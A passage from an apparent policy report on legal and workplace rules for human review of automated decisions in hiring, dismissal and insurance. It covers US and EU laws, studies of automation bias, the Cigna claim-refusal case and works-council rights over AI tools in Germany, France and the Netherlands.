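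Legislators specified what the doctor must consider because the history of such denials showed that requiring only a doctor's signature would not ensure a proper review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims they refused over two months.

California's legislature also tried to cover dismissals in 2025, when it passed Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relied primarily on software would have needed a person to review the output and gather other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file. The bill would also have required employers to notify workers about a wide range of automated tools. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October,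 saying that the notices would apply even to innocuous tools and that the state should first see how the privacy regulations worked. In 2026 the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced Senate Bill 947, which again aimed to stop employers from leaving discipline and dismissal to software.

Newsom's objection to the notices has some merit, because a firm could have to give notice of a program that only sorts shift requests. The objection is much weaker against requiring a person to look at the evidence before firing someone. The privacy regulations do not forbid automated dismissals.

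In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions, but the original version never took effect. It would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the impact of their systems and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators first delayed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as employment, housing and lending. Firms must give notice and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the technology's role. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review, to the extent that a review is commercially reasonable.

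Elsewhere, the rules for employers mostly concern discrimination. New York City requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools and notice to candidates. Illinois prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires notice. Neither law requires a person to review a rejection.

### What the 900 rejected applicants can demand

For the CV filter, much depends on where the job is.

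| Law | Does it cover the 900? | What the human must be able to do | Who must ensure it | What a rejected applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Change the decision after looking at the relevant data | Employer | Human intervention, a chance to respond, an explanation |
| AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Understand, disregard, reverse or stop the system | Vendor designs, employer staffs | An explanation, but no new decision |
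| Platform Work Directive | Not for an ordinary job | Override the system | Platform | Nothing, for an ordinary job |
| California privacy rules | Yes, if the employer is large enough | Nothing specific, unless the employer wants to avoid the rules or the opt-out | Employer | Notice and an explanation, often no opt-out |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes, from January 2027 | Reconsider the decision | Employer | An explanation, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
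| New York City's hiring law | Yes, if the tool largely determines the result | Nothing | Employer | Notice and a published audit summary |

The GDPR gives the applicants the most protection. If the employer did not get valid consent and cannot show that the filter was necessary, the rejections were unlawful from the start. Otherwise, each of the 900 may still ask for a person to review the decision, though the employer may have filled the job by then.

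Changing how the filter works can also change which rules apply. Suppose the employer switches off automatic rejection, so that the software ranks all 1,000 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 100 CVs. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking would probably still count as a decision, because the recruiter relied on it to choose which CVs to read. The AI Act would still treat the tool as high-risk. In California, the employer could argue that a person chose how far to read, but that argument should fail because the person did not analyse any information about the other 900 applicants.

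### Employers' objections on cost and delay

Employers' organisations object to new rules, but they do not usually defend automated dismissal. BusinessEurope, the main EU employers' federation, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and weaken negotiations between employers and unions, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. In its response, *First phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU*, SGI Europe, an association of employers in public services, asks for proportionate measures and for governments to implement and enforce existing rules first.

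This last argument seems reasonable because the AI Act's duties for employers have not yet started, but EU legislators postponed those duties partly in response to complaints about cost. Enforcing the existing rules also would not help employees if the software that sets their shifts falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

The time human review takes depends mainly on when it happens. If a recruiter had to read all 900 CVs before the employer sent any rejections, it would take 45 hours at three minutes each. If applicants had to ask for a review, and one in twenty did, a careful ten-minute review of each would take seven and a half hours in total. Review on request takes less time because nobody reviews the other 855 CVs, though the filter may have rejected some of those applicants by mistake.

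Requiring a person to make every refusal creates more work in some industries than in others. California's insurance law lets software approve requests for treatment but requires a doctor to refuse them. Insurers approve most requests, so the doctor handles only a small share. Employers reject nearly all applicants, so a similar law for hiring would leave the recruiter with 90% of the CVs.

Salovaara asks in Demokraatti whether an employer can hold workers responsible for errors in AI output that it gave them no time to check. If it can, an employer that cuts review time saves money while its workers take the blame for mistakes.

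Delay is the more serious objection when a fast decision protects someone. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver has assaulted her, a platform has good reason to block the driver's account at once, but the Platform Work Directive requires a person to make that decision, so the platform needs staff at night. A large company probably has them already, but a local delivery app with 30 couriers may not be able to afford them. Legislators could let software block an account for a few hours until a person reviews the case, though they would need a firm time limit to prevent a temporary block from becoming a dismissal.

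For ordinary decisions, legislators can set a deadline to prevent firms from passing the delay caused by human review on to the people affected. California's insurers normally have five business days to decide on a planned treatment and 72 hours in urgent cases, whether or not they use AI, so an insurer with too few doctors reviewing cases cannot lawfully make patients wait longer. Without such a limit, an employer could offer a rejected applicant a human review that starts after somebody else has taken the job.

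## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Human oversight mandates rest on the assumption that a person reviewing an AI's output will notice when it is wrong. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) made the first full case against that assumption. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 documents on the oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American courts and child welfare.

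Some of the policies have the same gap as Article 22 of the GDPR, because they restrict only decisions that software makes alone. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and Green cites evidence that officials often use that discretion badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

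The strictest policies require "meaningful" human oversight, but Green finds little evidence that the usual ways of providing it work. Most officials in high-stakes settings could already override the software. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check.

Green concludes that these policies can do harm because they make flawed software look safe and shift the blame for its errors from an agency's leaders to its front-line staff. He wants agencies to publish evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. Walter (2023) argues similarly in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act that firms and agencies should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

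However, Green also cites evidence that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. His review does not pool the results of the studies it discusses, so it cannot show how large the problem is on average.

### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most human oversight mandates are written for.

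The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when people had to choose among fixed options, as a recruiter does with a pile of CVs.

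When people did better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

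If the law requires a person to make the decision, the most relevant comparison is between people using the AI and people working alone, and the AI helps. If the reviewer's purpose is to catch the AI's errors, the findings are less encouraging, because reviewers seem to add least where the AI is strongest. An employer has to test its staff and its software separately to know which situation it is in, and very few of the laws require that.

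### Discriminatory recommendations in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third worked without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from an AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

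The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the discriminatory AI changed their decisions, as those who worked alone tended to favour women and those who used it tended to favour men. The AI that ignored gender removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality.

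Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected much of the AI's advice, but their decisions still reflected some of its prejudice, so a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI.

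The 13 professionals who were interviewed put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's in-house policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

An American experiment found much closer agreement with the AI. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 paid online participants, who were not professional recruiters, four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. Without AI, participants favoured neither white nor non-white candidates. When a simulated AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants picked mostly white candidates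 about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, they did so 9% of the time. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on the behaviour of real language models, it favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

These percentages do not measure how often people accept a wrong answer. Following the AI on any one shortlist never meant choosing a worse candidate, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and the AI never recommended the fifth, who was unqualified. The bias existed only in the pattern across many shortlists, so a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time cannot spot it, and someone has to count the results by group.

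### Trained professionals and newer models

Experience reduces automation bias without removing it. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product that was wrong this often would be unlikely to reach a clinic, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often they would make mistakes at work.

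Training in AI does not fully protect reviewers either. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented cases and could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice offered to one group. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and the group offered flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores, according to NEJM Clinician.

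Doctors can also do worse by underusing good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

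Some later results are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work that suggests larger gains when doctors have AI training or work through a case with the model. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools and varies in size with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

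GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind the models that firms can buy in late 2026. Better models make fewer errors, which is good for customers and patients but makes human review harder to justify on accuracy grounds.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong ones, which is 15, and leaves 35. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 right ones, which is 19. After the review there are 54 errors, four more than before.

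Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review removes e·c errors per output and adds (1 − e)·w. It therefore reduces errors only if

e·c > (1 − e)·w.

Only the quality of the AI varies in the table. The reviewer always corrects 30% of wrong outputs and overturns 2% of right ones.

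| AI's error rate | Errors in 1,000 | Corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors after review | Highest w at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 | 0.3% |

With a 1% error rate, the reviewer can wrongly overturn only about three in a thousand right answers before the review does net harm. A reviewer who catches more errors can overturn more right answers, but not many more. The most experienced radiologists were still right 45.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If they corrected that share of errors when the AI was wrong 5% of the time, they could wrongly overturn up to 2.4% of right answers before the review did net harm.

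The formula counts every error equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. In the example with 54 errors, the reviewer prevented 15 mistakes and caused 19, so the review was still worthwhile if each prevented mistake would have done at least 1.3 times as much harm as each new one. A hospital might accept many needless second scans to avoid one missed tumour. Legislators can also limit the harm from reviewers' mistakes by requiring review only of refusals, as California does for health insurance. A doctor who wrongly overturns a refusal there costs the insurer money but does not deprive a patient of treatment.

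The arithmetic also shows a problem with judging oversight by how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Green notes that several guidance documents treat a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. But if an AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000, a perfect reviewer overturns only those 10, and a reviewer who overturns 50 to satisfy an inspector is wrong at least 40 times. An inspector cannot tell from a very low override rate alone whether the reviewer is not reading the cases or the AI makes few errors.

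### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused using software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software checks whether the test or treatment on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna considers it necessary. According to ProPublica, the doctors refused the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

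At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months.

The cost of that time explains the design. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it went on to do so. Its officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. At $200 per refusal, ordinary review would have cost almost $3.6 million, so Cigna would have had no financial reason to refuse these claims if doctors had actually reviewed them.

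Cigna called the report "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's. In its public reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it speeds up payments to doctors. The company said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had the treatment, and automatically pays the vast majority of these claims. It also said that claims refused through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims.

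Both sets of figures can be true. At the reported pace, Cigna would refuse 1.8 million claims a year, which is under 1% if it handles more than 180 million, or ten for each of its 18 million members. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor who approves 50 refusals in ten seconds is not checking the software's answers.

Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. A lawsuit against the company alleges that about 80% of appealed refusals were overturned, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). If both figures held for the 300,000 refusals, 15,000 people would have appealed and 12,000 would have won, while nobody would have reviewed the other 285,000 refusals again. The 80% rate may not hold for refusals that nobody appealed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But even if only one in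 ten of those refusals was wrong, that would be 28,500 mistakes, more than twice the number corrected on appeal. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the lawsuit go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true, Courthouse News reported.

### What makes review better

Asking reviewers to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper that applies the same idea to AI models that use other software. Deciding first gives reviewers something to compare with the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then made 560 assessments with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in only 67 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong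 one, so the advice produced nine more errors than it removed. The decline among the radiologists was far larger, but the two tasks differ too much for a clean comparison. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

But reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's output take about as long as they would without AI. A recruiter who reads all 900 rejected CVs before seeing their scores saves no time. She could instead score a random 100 of them without seeing the software's scores. At three minutes each, this takes five hours and gives the employer an estimate of the filter's error rate.

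Choosing which cases to review can help more than asking reviewers to be more vigilant. Suppose the employer can identify 100 doubtful cases among the 1,000, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer corrects nine of them and wrongly overturns one right answer, which leaves 42 errors instead of 54. If the extra time per case lets the reviewer correct 60% of the errors, 33 remain. Doubtful cases are hard to find, because an AI may be confident even when it is wrong. 20 errors also remain among the 900 cases that nobody reads, so the people affected still need a way to complain.

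Reviewers also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security counters this by having software add fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags. An employer could similarly plant recommendations it knows to be wrong, provided it removes any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone.

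Planted errors also let the employer measure c, the share of AI errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 15 out of 50, the true rate probably lies between about 19% and 44%. That is imprecise but far better than a supervisor's impression. It is harder to measure w, the share of correct recommendations the reviewer wrongly overturns. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer's limit for w is 0.3%, so even 1,000 recommendations known to be right would produce only about three wrongful overturns at the limit. The Parliament Magazine published a call for mandatory tests of human overseers under the AI Act. The call's backers had found in their own experiment that people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

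Requiring reviewers to give a reason whenever they override the AI may discourage overrides. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure each time they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, letting more wrong ones through but also overturning fewer right ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it. An employer that wants reasons could ask for a line of explanation on a sample of decisions, whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or not, so that overriding takes no more work than agreeing. It should then tell reviewers how their decisions turned out, which the professionals in the Commission's experiment said they weren't told.

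In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not clearly raise accuracy. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct answers.

The type of error had the most influence on what participants caught. They corrected 82% of wrong digits and 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. This may be why explanations help in some settings and not in others. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. If a voice agent refused a refund, a reviewer could check the contract clause it relied on and the payment date in seconds, but a list of the factors that lowered an applicant's score to 43 would give her nothing to check. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and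 colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect on average. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 50 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 that is testing whether it helps to show doctors the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

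### What accuracy figures leave out

Supporters of human review can reply that it does more than reduce errors. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may want a person who can listen, give reasons and take responsibility for the outcome. A legislator could reasonably accept 54 errors instead of 50 to provide that, just as courts accept slower decisions to allow a hearing.

The reply is a good one, but it holds only under certain conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two: the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds meets neither condition. In such cases, as Green argues, the signature mainly protects the managers who chose the software and set the pace. Rucker and Armstrong, in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured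 Her*, report that Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on decisions, and that one of them, Debby Day, said her bosses cared more about speed than about being right.

An appeal is more likely to serve both accountability and accuracy. The person affected can supply facts the software lacked, and the decisions that reach the reviewer are more likely to be wrong. If half of 100 appeals are justified, even the reviewer who catches only 30% of errors corrects 15 decisions and wrongly overturns one.

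Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test had by then confirmed one. He won his appeal seven months after taking the test, when an outside reviewer read his records and found it justified.

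## Works councils and collective agreements

A German works council can object before an employer switches on a new system, and on some subjects the employer must then delay the launch. Staff can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, and the employer pays its costs. Germany's Works Constitution Act sets out the council's rights, and since 2021 its sections on planning, outside experts and staff selection have mentioned AI by name.

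### An AI assistant in a German call centre

Suppose the electricity supplier is German and wants to keep its 200 call handlers but give each of them an AI assistant. The program listens to calls, suggests answers and writes notes afterwards. Managers pick a vendor in January and plan to start in April.

Under section 90 of the Act, the supplier must inform the council while it is still planning how to use AI, hand over the relevant documents and discuss how the assistant will affect the handlers' work. It must do this early enough for the council's suggestions to change the plan, so telling the council in March, after signing the contract, would be too late. But managers can still go ahead after hearing the council's objections. Lawyers disagree on whether a court may halt a project merely because the employer skipped consulting the council.

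The council probably cannot judge the vendor's documents on its own, so it asks for an expert. A German council usually has to show that it needs one, but under section 80 the need is presumed when the council has to assess AI. The supplier and the council still have to agree on the person, the fee and the task, or let a labour court decide. An expert who charged €1,500 a day for five days would cost the supplier €7,500, or €37.50 per call handler.

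The expert finds that the program records how long each handler takes, how often they reject its suggestions and how annoyed the customer sounds. The supplier needs the council's consent for such a system. Section 87 requires consent for technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the Federal Labour Court has long read "designed" as "capable", so the requirement applies even though the supplier only wanted shorter calls. The court does not exempt trivial tools, and in 2018 it held that an employer needed consent to record attendance in an Excel spreadsheet.

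The supplier may not start the assistant until the council consents. If the supplier does so anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it, with an interim order if the matter is urgent.

If talks fail, either side can call a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they work under a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If the two sides cannot agree on a chair, a court appoints one, normally within four weeks. The chair abstains in the first vote. If it is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote, which usually settles it. The board has no deadline for reaching a decision. Its decision replaces the agreement that the two sides failed to reach, and either side can challenge it in court within two weeks on the ground that the board exceeded its discretion.

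If the talks collapse in May, a court appoints the board's chair in June, and the board decides in September, the assistant will start five months late. The board would probably allow the assistant on condition that supervisors see only team averages and the vendor deletes individual logs after 30 days. If the supplier had approached the council the previous autumn, it might have kept its April start date.

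The council has less power over automated decisions and the dismissals that may follow. If the supplier later buys a voice agent that decides refunds alone, the council cannot force the supplier to have a person decide them. If the supplier then wants to dismiss 150 handlers, it must try to reach a compromise with the council on whether and how to make the cuts, but the conciliation board can impose only a social plan, which mainly sets severance pay. The council has more power over training. When an employer changes the work so much that its employees' skills no longer suffice, the council can demand training, and the board decides if the employer refuses.

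Employers also need the council's consent for guidelines on selecting people for recruitment, transfer or dismissal, and since 2021 this has expressly included guidelines that an AI system draws up. If the employer with 1,000 applicants were German, its council could probably reject a cut-off of 60 points until the employer agreed to have a recruiter read the CVs just below it.

### ChatGPT in Hamburg

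A medical technology manufacturer published guidelines on its intranet that let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. According to the law firm Loschelder (2024), use was voluntary but required a private account, which employees had to pay for themselves (Fingerle and Schubert 2024). The works council asked the Hamburg labour court for a temporary injunction against the tools and the guidelines.

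On 16 January 2024 the court refused the works council's request. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. It also rejected the council's claims based on its rights over workplace conduct and health protection, Employment Law Worldview reports.

This was an interim ruling by a court of first instance, so other courts may decide differently. Under its reasoning, the electricity supplier could avoid the council's veto by telling its handlers to use their own accounts. That would be reckless, because customers' names and payment problems would end up in up to 200 private accounts that the supplier could neither search nor delete, which would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR. A company licence would be safer for customers because the supplier would control the data, but it would usually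 also let an administrator see who used the tool and when, so the supplier would again need the council's consent.

### French courts and early launches

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, before they introduce new technology, and may not use it until the consultation ends, according to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). The council's opinion is advisory, so it cannot veto the supplier's assistant, but it can ask a judge to suspend the assistant if the supplier starts using it before the consultation ends. The procedure can delay a project by one month, or two if the council brings in an expert, according to Mondaq.

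In the first such case over AI, a company told its council in January 2024 about several planned AI applications but refused to consult it. The council sued in June. The company opened a consultation in September, but employees were already using some of the tools in what it called an experimental phase. On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, outside Paris, ruled that this phase was already a first implementation and suspended the tools until the consultation ended, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, an article by a CMS employment lawyer. If the company had consulted the council at once, the consultation could have ended by the end of March 2024, even with an expert involved. Its refusal led to two court cases and more than a year of dispute.

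In February 2026 a Paris court found that a company did not have to consult its works council about a four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant with volunteers, although the council had appointed an expert. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the trial was short, the company had not decided on a full rollout, and the assistant was not aimed at particular tasks or jobs. The court also rejected the argument that higher productivity is in itself a risk to employees' health.

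The other main dispute is over what counts as new technology. In July 2025 a court in Créteil, another Paris suburb, suspended AI tools that transcribed recordings, edited text for style and drafted articles at a trade-press company. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the judge held that AI was plainly a new technology likely to affect working conditions in the press, but let the company's working groups on AI continue. Managers had to switch off all the generative AI tools they had provided. According to SNJ-CGT (2025), a journalists' union that was party to the dispute, the experts' reviews began in late September and took two months, and the unions then demanded an urgent rethink of the whole plan. If the company obeyed the order, its journalists worked without the tools for more than four months.

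In September 2025 a Paris judge suspended the wider rollout of a secure generative AI platform at France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, until its works council had given its opinion. France Télévisions had built the platform after noticing more and more employees connecting to outside AI sites from their work computers, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025). About 800 people already used it, and the broadcaster wanted to open it to everyone. The judge took a different view of a new version of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters such as leave. The broadcaster had consulted the council on the original version, and the judge found that the new one only added topics and documents, although it ran on a large language model.

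Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, criticises this in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. The judge conceded that the platform's effect on employees was not precisely known, so in his view she ordered a consultation on mere suspicion. He argues that any effects should have been visible, since 800 people had used the platform for months. His complaint is reasonable, but France Télévisions was better placed than the council to study the effects during those months. If councils had to prove an effect first, employers would consult them only after it had set in.

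In January 2026 the Nanterre court went further. CS Group, a software company with 2,241 employees, was replacing a program that employees used to list their skills and generate CVs. The judge accepted that the old program already used AI and that its replacements did not do substantially more. She still ordered a consultation, because the company planned to extend the new tools from two business units to all employees and to use the data in annual appraisals. Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) sets a penalty of €500 a day for failing to open the consultation and another €500 a day for continuing the rollout, each for at most 90 days. CS Group could therefore have owed at most €90,000, or about €40 per employee. It had already paused the rollout while waiting for the ruling.

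CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that judges now look more at a tool's effects on work than at whether it is technically new. Flichy Grangé report that the Paris Court of Appeal also read the law broadly in May 2026, holding that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere, and that a council keeps its right even if some employees have already used AI on their own initiative.

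Unions are now using these rulings. On 30 September 2026, a managers' union at RATP, which runs the Paris metro, lodged a formal complaint that the company was rolling out AI without consulting staff representatives, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026). RATP's staff elections were due three weeks later, so the union also had a reason to show staff it was acting.

### The Dutch consent right

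A Dutch works council has a veto much like the German one. Employers need its consent for rules on systems that are intended or suitable for monitoring employees' attendance, behaviour or performance, and for rules on handling their personal data. The Dutch statute explicitly includes suitable systems, whereas German courts had to interpret their statute to cover them. Employers must also let the council advise on important new technology. An employer that rejects the advice must wait a month before acting, and the council can appeal to a specialised court in Amsterdam.

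If the council refuses consent, the employer has to ask a judge for permission. The judge may grant it only if the refusal is unreasonable or the employer has weighty organisational, economic or social reasons.

| | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest employer covered | 5 employees | 50 employees | 50 people |
| Council's right over the AI assistant | Consent, if it can monitor staff | An opinion before it starts | Consent to rules on monitoring, advice on important technology |
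| If the two sides disagree | A conciliation board decides | The employer may go ahead | The employer needs a judge's permission |
| If the employer starts too early | A court can order it to stop | A court can suspend the system | The council can declare the decision void within a month |

### Who has a council

Most German firms have no works council, because employees have to organise an election to get one and many never do. In the annual survey by Germany's Institute for Employment Research, fewer than one in ten eligible private-sector workplaces had a council in the early 2020s. The workplaces with councils were mostly large, so they employed about 40% of private-sector workers. Dutch companies with at least 50 people must have a council, but government surveys in the late 2010s found one in only about two-thirds of them. In France, elected representatives cover roughly three-quarters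 of employees in firms with at least ten staff, but the smaller of these firms have no duty to consult on new technology.

Small and medium-sized firms that use AI or algorithmic management are therefore the least likely to have employee representatives who could object. Where a works council exists, it may lack the time or knowledge to use its rights.

German public offices have staff councils under separate laws. Legislators did not add AI to the federal law, though some observers want them to, according to Zöllner's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (2024). Some staff councils have negotiated their own rules. Stuttgart's city administration must assess an AI application before using it, including its effect on the intensity of work and whether the staff council could still influence it, according to DGB Baden-Württemberg, the regional branch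 of Germany's main union confederation.

### What American unions have won by contract

American employees have no statutory works councils, and federal labour law makes it risky for an employer to set up a similar body. Workers who want a say over AI generally have to form a union and secure it in a contract. Only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union.

The Writers Guild of America won the best-known terms in 2023, after a 148-day strike against the film and television studios. Under the contract, studios could not credit AI as a writer. They also could not treat AI text as source material, because doing so might have let them pay a human writer less for a "rewrite". Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave them. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train models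 on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object.

The same contract set minimum sizes for many television writers' rooms. Without the minimums, a studio could have complied with the AI terms and still cut a room from six writers to one. The minimums alone would have let it hire the required number of writers and make them polish a model's drafts.

Journalists at the news company Politico have tested whether such clauses can be enforced. Their contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice of technology that would materially change their work, and to ensure human oversight when it used AI for newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI summaries of live political events, and it later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The journalists' union challenged both in arbitration, and the arbitrator ruled in late 2025 that Politico had broken the contract. This is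 one of the few cases in which someone outside a firm has enforced a human oversight requirement against it, although the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared.

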